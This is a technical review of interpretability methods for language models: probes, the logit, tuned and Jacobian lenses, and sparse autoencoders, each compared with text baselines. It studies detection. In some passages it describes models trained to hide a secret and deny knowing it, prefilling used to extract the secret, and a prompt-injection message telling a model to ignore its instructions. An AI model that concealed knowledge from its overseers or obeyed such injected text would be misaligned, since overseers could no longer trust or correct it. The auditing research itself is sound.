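Many probes aim to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Answer length is a strong baseline for this task. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests scores computed from hidden states without labels, so its results don't apply directly to trained probes. One such score, Eigenscore, measures how consistent the hidden states are across repeated answers. On three question-answering datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.747 for a Llama model and 0.694 for a Mistral model, compared with 0.721 and 0.713 for the average length of the sampled answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other.

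How researchers label wrong answers can hide this problem. Many studies used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises even correct answers if they are long. In one test on the Mistral model, Eigenscore's AUROC was 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 when a language model judged correctness. However, length doesn't explain every success. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts answers into four groups by length, and its hidden-state detector beats an external judge in all of them, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 against 0.894 to 0.968.

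A better comparison starts with everything an observer could get without hidden states and then adds them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this with a baseline S that combined the question, the answer's text and format, the model's token probabilities and its consistency across samples. For hidden states H, they define the gain as

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

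In one task, models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
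| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Used alone, the hidden states predicted errors best on the identifier task, but there they added almost nothing to the baseline. For Qwen, the identifiers themselves predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, because some invented ones recur. The largest gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li, Ma and Wang gave the baseline Llama's full response as well as the option it chose, so the weaker baseline had made the hidden states look more useful than they were.

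A probe that predicts errors before the model answers can't use the answer's length or wording as a shortcut, but it can still use the question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the probe can predict its errors from the topic. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, also point to question type, since guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. They estimate how well the question alone predicts errors, subtract this from the probe's performance, and conclude that existing methods rely heavily on such shortcuts.

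Shortcuts of this kind should fail when the topic changes. Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on general trivia and compared them with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers trained on text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the question. On trivia, the embedding classifiers did slightly better than the probes. On new topics, the probes beat the best baseline for each model, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 points on questions about the birth years of notable people. No method did well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

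This is good evidence that the hidden states contained something the embeddings lacked, but another language model's hidden states might contain it too. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors from a different model's hidden states. Overall, these did about as well as probes on the model's own states. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so the paper then tested only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own hidden states had a small advantage for factual questions and none for maths. In a rerun that added a larger model to the comparison, the factual advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC.

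Even this advantage is hard to interpret. On these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so a probe on the other model's states loses accuracy if it has learned to predict that model's success. The gap could therefore overstate how much a model's states reveal about its own answers, though it's hard to explain without some model-specific signal. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a predictor trained on records of past answers transferred to models from other families, which supports the view that much of what makes correctness predictable is shared across models.

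*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts at the same question before either has stated an answer. A probe trained on hidden states from 48 tokens ranked the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. A classifier trained on the text of the same tokens did about as well, at 75%, using TF-IDF, a word count that gives rare words more weight.

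Another baseline is the model's own choice of answer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using a direction fitted to the hidden states for 50 labelled questions. In all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the direction was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the best method of reading the model's choice from its scores for the answer letters. In 34 of the 36, it was more accurate than another standard method, which scores the text of each option. Whether hidden states appear to contain extra knowledge can therefore depend on how researchers read the model's output.

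The direction did much better on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, beating the output in 11 of the 12 models. But a direction fitted to the answers without the questions achieved 96% of that accuracy, so Armstrong and colleagues attributed most of the advantage to the answer text. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) also reports that probes outperform a model's answers on economic statistics, especially uncommon ones, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports the same for several multiple-choice benchmarks. Part of the probes' advantage may come from the labelled examples used to fit them to the task.

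### Truth and lies in different words

Rewording the inputs is an easy way to test whether a probe has learned more than the phrasing of its training set, and some probes fail this test badly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions with their original wording. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, even when the paraphrase only replaced words with synonyms.

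The correctness probe in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did better, with an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. These paraphrases were much milder, because they only added openings such as "To be precise" to the answers.

Detecting lies is harder still, because a model that lies has usually been instructed to, and a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) controlled for this by inserting responses that made no relevant claim, so there was no lie to detect. Probes still distinguished deceptive instructions from others. A high AUROC on such data could therefore come from information anyone could read in the prompt.

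Role-play causes a different failure. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a well-known truth probe scored 0.628, close to chance, on responses that models gave while playing characters with false beliefs. Reading the hidden state at the end of the response instead of the end of the statement helped considerably, and changing the format and training examples helped further. Some of the failure therefore came from how researchers had built the probe.

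### Where probes beat text baselines

Probes have clearly beaten word counts in several tests where the vocabulary was uninformative or misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to identify which capabilities a request needs, then tests them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the capability, and also beat classifiers based on word sequences and text embeddings.

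The moral judgement probe in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that share the morally loaded verb and differ only in context. The probe scores 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data, while single words predict the label with a score of 0.63. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), classifiers determine how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question and must get both cases in a pair right. TF-IDF solved 4 of 49 pairs, and the two neural text baselines solved two and none. A classifier using the model's own scores for the answer options solved fewer than half as many pairs as the hidden-state probe.

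An easy test can hide the advantage of hidden states over a simple baseline. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses probes to predict how difficult a problem is for a reasoning model. A TF-IDF baseline did almost as well as the hidden states on the benchmark's official split, but much worse than they did on 497 other problems.

In these cases the label depends on how words combine, or the test uses material where the earlier word cues no longer work. Hidden states have an advantage here because the language model has processed the text using what it learned in training, while a word-count classifier learns only from the labelled examples. Beating a word count is therefore evidence that the model represents meaning, but not that it has privileged information, because another language model might represent the same meaning. In the difficulty probes, for example, the rankings of problems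 from four different models had correlations of at least 0.926.

### Information present and information used

A probe can beat every text baseline and still fail to explain an output, if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing information from hidden states and observing what changed. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the direction it relied on. In the simplest case, with a single direction w, this means replacing each hidden state h with

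h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained another probe on the result, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Because any deletion may damage a model, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The model was BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. In the first experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

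| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
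| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing that information from BERT's hidden states did not reduce its word-prediction accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did, so BERT's predictions depended on the part-of-speech directions. Elazar and colleagues concluded the same about grammatical relations, but that result is less convincing because removing 738 random directions already destroyed most of the model's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with importance for word prediction.

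The test removes only information that a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer, so BERT might have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by one or two points, slightly more than the random control did.

Researchers can also push a hidden state along a probe's direction instead of deleting that direction. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, pushing a Qwen model's hidden states along the difficulty direction changed what the probe predicted from later layers but did not change the length of the model's reasoning. The probe's good predictions on new problems are therefore no evidence that this direction controls how long the model reasons.

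*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tests a model that must report the right value from among many candidates. On trials where the model answered incorrectly, a probe on its final layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The probe was accurate about what the hidden state contained, but using it to predict the model's answer would have failed on most of those trials.

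## The logit lens and related readouts

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labelled examples. It ranks the model's whole vocabulary at any layer, so it can reveal a word that nobody was looking for.

### From a hidden state to a list of words

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the method from the way each layer adds to the hidden state. If Fₗ stands for everything that layer l adds and n is the last layer, the model's final scores, written in terms of the hidden state at layer l, are

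logits = W · norm(hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ) + Fₗ₊₁(hₗ₊₁) + … + Fₙ(hₙ))

Here W is the output matrix, and norm is a final normalisation step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would add:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

In an invented example, a model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The rows of the output matrix are (−2, 0) for "color", (0, 2) for "Mars" and (2, 0) for "red". The normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

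| Layer | Hidden state | After normalisation | "color" | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (−3, 1) | (−1.34, 0.45) | 85% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 20 | (1, 3) | (0.45, 1.34) | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| 30 (last) | (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | 0.4% | 14% | 85% |

The last row is the model's actual output. A reader of the text sees only "red", but the lens also shows "Mars", an intermediate step toward the answer.

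### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, which matters little near the end of a model but more at earlier layers. If the later layers add nearly the same vector to every hidden state, the lens leaves it out. Different layers may also store the same information along different directions, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Suppose an earlier layer of the invented model stored the planet with the opposite sign, as (1, −3). The information about Mars would be intact, but the logit lens would rank "red" first and "Mars" last.

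Some real models show large errors of this kind. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input token.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects the hidden state before decoding it:

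tuned lens(hₗ) = lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The tuned lens uses a separate matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ for each layer, fitted to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. In the invented example, a matrix that flips the sign of the second number would restore "Mars". The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and it also worked on models where the logit lens failed. In three of these models, when the worked examples in a prompt had wrong answers, the reading's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The earlier layers therefore contained better answers than the models' final outputs.

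The tuned lens did less well against a simple baseline. Belrose and colleagues added a message to multiple-choice prompts that told the model to ignore its other instructions and print a wrong answer. They then tried to detect these attacks by looking for unusual patterns in the lens's readings across layers. On five of nine tasks, their better detector and the baseline, which measured how far a single middle-layer hidden state was from those of normal prompts, both had an AUROC of 1.00. On the other four, the tuned lens scored higher once (0.81 against 0.57), tied once and scored lower twice. Turning hidden states into word probabilities therefore added little to detection. Every attack also used the same sentence, so anyone who knew the wording could have found it with a text search.

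### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach. They wanted to find the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here each entry gives the change in one number of the final hidden state per small change in one number of an earlier hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over every pair of a position t and a position t′ at or after it:

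Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer l, t)

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens. The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with how the word is used in that prompt.

In a comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses gave different readouts for one prompt that needed two steps of reasoning. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward. It is trained to predict the output, so it tends to show the output instead of the steps before it.

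On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, the Jacobian lens recovered those words best, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It was worse than both the logit lens and the tuned lens at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider desirable. None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the network. The tuned lens still predicted the next token better than the logit lens there, but almost all of its advantage came from the vector bₗ, which is the same for every input.

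The intermediate words appeared in neither the prompts nor the outputs, so the lenses could not have copied them. However, nobody tested how well an observer could guess the words from the prompt alone, and anyone who knows the planets could guess "Mars". The comparison shows that the lenses recover steps in the model's computation, but it does not measure uplift.

A Jacobian reading is a ranked list of single tokens, and how useful it is can depend on which tokens a researcher counts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such readings to predict whether a model will output a planted marker. A readout taken from Anthropic had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, close to chance, while one with a longer word list reached 0.717. The readings also split longer expressions such as "prompt injection" into separate words, without indicating that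 the words belong together.

### Changing the reading to change the text

If a reading is correct, editing it should change what the model writes. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It compared the logit lens, tuned lens, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes, with steering vectors and prompting as baselines. A steering vector is the average difference between hidden states for text with and without a topic.

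To edit a logit-lens reading, the researchers raised the chosen word's score above all the others, then used an approximate inverse of the output matrix to turn the scores back into a hidden state. The models continued 210 open-ended prompts, such as the opening of a haiku, while the researchers steered them towards ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. The intervention success rate was the share of continuations that mentioned the topic. The coherence–intervention tradeoff was how far the quality of the text dropped as success rose. Another language model rated the quality, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

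For these simple topics, the lenses generally had the highest success rates for a given size of edit, except on Gemma, where they did not beat ReFT-r1, a dictionary of features trained with labels. With coherence close to normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better tradeoff than any of the methods. The probes classified the topics with 100% accuracy on test data but steered poorly, probably because they had learned incidental features of the training sentences.

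The results were less consistent for religious references, gendered language and writing in French. Only prompting did well across both models tested, and the logit lens could not be used for French. The scoring of the simple topics also favors the lenses, because an edit that raises the score of "coffee" is likely to pass a test that looks for the word "coffee".

These results are from 2024, before the Jacobian lens. Bhalla and colleagues note that AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, led to similar findings. Gurnee and colleagues later tested swapping one intermediate concept for another. The answer changed to match the new concept substantially more often with Jacobian-lens directions than with logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens and tuned lens as mainly decoding tools with little use for intervention.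 This understates their use on simple topics, where interventions with them worked about half the time.

### Models that keep secrets

Steering experiments don't measure whether a reading tells an observer anything new. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did measure this, using three kinds of model that they had trained to keep a secret:

- One gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it.
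- One follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
- One answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

The observer, called the auditor, was a smaller language model. It read one exchange and guessed the secret, with or without extra information. Standard prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint. Direct prompts pressed the model to reveal its secret, and it usually refused.

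On direct prompts, the auditor could also use methods that need no internal signals. One was prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, in case it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the instruction, it gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

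| Auditor's information | Word, standard | Instruction, standard | Gender, standard | Word, direct | Instruction, direct | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| + logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| + similarity to input vectors | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| + SAE feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
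| + words closest to SAE features | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| + prefilled reply | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| + user's next message | not tested | not tested | not tested | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

On standard prompts, the logit lens doubled the auditor's accuracy on the secret word and helped with gender, but it made guesses about the encoded instruction worse. Comparing hidden states with the model's input vectors worked much better for the instruction, perhaps because it can identify the word the model is currently decoding, while the logit lens is meant to show the next token. SAE descriptions were the best signal for gender.

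Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor readings from the models as they were before the secret training. Logit-lens words from these earlier models cut its accuracy on the secret word from 42.1% to 19.4%. The gain in the main test therefore came from what the trained model's hidden states contained. But the auditor was small, with 4 billion parameters. In one exchange the model hinted at something that is both a metal and a color, and a stronger auditor might have guessed "gold" without the lens.

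When prompts asked directly about the secret, text-only methods easily beat the internal readings at recovering the instruction and the gender. No method recovered the secret word well, but having the model write the user's message worked best. Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed the English word, because prefilling worked far better when they asked for the word in another language. The internal readings did poorly on direct prompts partly because a model can refuse a question without computing the secret.

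Nobody ran the text-only methods on standard prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the internal methods there. But an auditor who can prefill replies doesn't have to use standard prompts. Prefilling depends on finding a good opening, and ten candidate openings for the gender secret scored between 45% and 88% on the validation set. The researchers also tuned the internal methods, for instance by choosing the layers for the Gemma models empirically.

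The training data can also make a secret unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and the internal methods did far too well on the secret word. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with seven techniques, adjusting most of them to show a planted behaviour about equally often. The logit and Jacobian lenses still revealed the behaviour much more clearly with some training methods than with others. The size of the lens's gain on "gold" is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a secret learned in ordinary training.

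### What put the word there

A lens can show which word a model is preparing to output, or might output later, but not which part of the prompt caused it. The reading depends only on the hidden state at one position, so two prompts that lead to the same hidden state give the same reading. If "Mars" ranks first, the cause might be the phrase "fourth planet" or a mention of rusty soil two sentences earlier. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation. *U-Space* (2026) explains that averaging over many texts captures a general disposition to output a word, not the word's role in a particular prompt.

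Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction in the model's hidden states with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers 88% of the time. This is good evidence that these directions influence the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have not worked out what causes a concept to appear in the lens readout.

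To find which parts of the prompt caused an output, a researcher has to delete or change parts of it and run the model again, or trace the influence backwards with gradients. In experiments covered in a later section, researchers planted known decision rules in models, and the logit lens failed to track which inputs determined the answer.

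## Sparse autoencoder features as concept detectors

The logit lens can describe a hidden state only with tokens from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a separate dictionary of features from the hidden states. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept the model uses, such as basketball or bad grammar. Such a feature should also detect its concept well, and detectors are easy to compare with simple baselines.

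### From hidden states to features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the hidden state, ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + b)  ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned vectors, and the function σ sets most activations to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus c. The list z is much longer than h. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, includes versions with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

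Training balances accuracy against sparsity. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the loss for Gemma Scope as

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The function σ in these SAEs, called JumpReLU, keeps an activation only if it reaches that feature's learned threshold. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two alternatives. One penalises the sum of the activations instead of their number. The other, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the K largest activations.

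In an invented example, hidden states have two numbers and a TopK SAE with K = 1 has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder and decoder both use these directions and have no bias terms. For the hidden state (4, 3), the encoder computes 4, 3 and 5 and keeps only the 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which matches the hidden state exactly. For the hidden state (4.6, 2.2), the encoder computes 4.6, 2.2 and 5 and again keeps only the 5, so the decoder still returns (4, 3). Because both hidden states produce the same feature values, no classifier that sees only the features could tell them apart, although a probe trained on the hidden states could.

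Peng and colleagues give this loss of information as a reason for SAEs to do worse than ordinary probes at detecting a known concept. An SAE can still do better if the information it discards is mostly noise, or if it makes the useful information easier to find.

The simplest detector uses one feature and reports the concept as present if that feature's highest activation anywhere in the text exceeds a cutoff. A sparse probe combines several features. The usual method selects the k features with the largest absolute difference in average activation between texts with and without the concept, then trains a logistic regression on them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses this selection rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by how much information their firing gives about the label, and includes a probe on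 20 randomly chosen active features as a control.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected sparse probes to have an advantage when training data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less able to fit accidental patterns in the data.

The experiment used 113 yes/no classification tasks. Some were about facts, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan. Others were about the text itself, such as whether a tweet is happy, a sentence is grammatical or a headline ran on the front page. The main model was Gemma 2 9B, and the probes used its hidden state at the last token in layer 20. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes used 16 or 128 features. The five baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed hidden states, nearest neighbours, boosted decision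 trees and a small neural network. All five took the hidden states as input, so the experiment did not compare SAE probes with classifiers that read the text.

A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best one will sometimes get a good result by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They measured

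gain = test AUROC of the pick with SAE probes available − test AUROC of the pick without them

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance dropped slightly. They then tried four harder settings.

| Setting | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best pick with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
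| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best pick with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Changed distribution | Eight tasks with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two settings needed a direct comparison because validation results are unreliable when the validation labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the validation texts.

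Some design choices could have hurt the SAE probes. The practitioner had several SAE probes to choose from, which made it easier to pick one that had overfitted, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. But they also helped the SAE probes by using test scores to decide which SAEs and how many features to include. The SAE probes also did worse than the baselines on average when only the best method of each kind was compared. The main results held on Llama 3.1 8B, with different SAEs.

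One of the failures under a changed distribution has a clear cause. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the altered test texts were in French. A feature described as detecting mentions of living rooms or parlors had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English texts and 0.64 on the French ones. It did not respond to the French phrase, and it responded more to the English phrase than to its translation into any of 15 languages. The feature therefore detected something closer to an English expression than to the concept in its description.

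Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the sparse probes relied on irrelevant features. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but did not help on a third. These gains are small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64.

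### When the baseline reads only one token

In an earlier Anthropic study, Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Their probes used each feature's maximum activation over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their datasets. The share of datasets on which an SAE probe beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token.

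They then gave the baseline a way to read the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight:

score = Σₜ aₜ(hₜ·v), where aₜ = softmaxₜ(hₜ·q)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. When this option was available and both sides could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%, which means that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

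Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat a hidden-state baseline, which again used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement between studies to the use of last-token baselines. The studies also used different features, classifiers and ways of combining tokens, so their results need not contradict each other. For example, Gallifant and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried this, and it made their SAE probes worse.

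Probe performance rose slightly across eight newer SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reuses the 113 tasks with a different baseline, the individual neurons in the model's feedforward layers. It argues that many features of transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, are essentially individual neurons. Where that is true, the same units could have been read directly from the model without training a dictionary.

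### Wrong labels and accidental cues

Features come with descriptions, so they might help people find problems in a dataset even if they do not classify better. In one of the 113 tasks, probes had to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single feature that responded mainly to full stops did this with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

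Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression pointed to the same flaw, so finding it did not require an SAE. They ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

The second case involved CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Logistic regression also flagged this sentence. The majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the CoLA labels in a sample of 1,000, whereas native speakers disagreed with 13% in an earlier check.

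The SAE did have an advantage on the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA's labels. On these, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature SAE probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The single feature had only one number to fit to the faulty labels, compared with thousands for logistic regression. This makes it useful for finding mislabelled examples, though logistic regression was enough to reveal that the dataset had a problem. All three had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

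The feature descriptions could also be misleading. A feature described as detecting the names of researchers and scientific authors identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Another, described as detecting mathematical or programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, apparently because it responded to text length.

### Harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using them to detect requests with harmful intent. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They modified some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to get a model to comply, and others with instructions that made the request harmless,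 such as asking how many words it contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions.

A linear probe on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the probe. Sparse probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than the linear probe on new ones.

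The linear probe succeeded, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful requests often failed on new datasets. The training data are a likely reason for the difference. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and their training set included harmless prompts that looked harmful.

SAEs had helped with that cleaning. One of the features that best separated the two original datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues point out that fixing such flaws also improved the linear probe, which biased the comparison somewhat against SAEs. They thought they could probably have found the flaws in other ways, given more time.

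Part of the gap came from information the SAEs had lost, since probes trained on the reconstructed hidden states generally did slightly worse than probes trained on the originals. The team cited this result and failures on other tasks when it decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but it did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

### Finding the right feature

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a larger set of concepts. It used published descriptions of SAE features as the source of 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote texts that included each concept. The test set also contained difficult negatives, which were texts that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives the average AUROC of some of the methods.

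| Method | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average hidden states | Hidden states | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | Text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | One feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | Text | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | One feature | 0.695 |

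The last row is the score for the feature whose description supplied the concept. Using the feature that best separated the 144 training examples instead raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore often contained a reasonable detector, but choosing a feature by its description missed it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs did poorly at least partly because the descriptions tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

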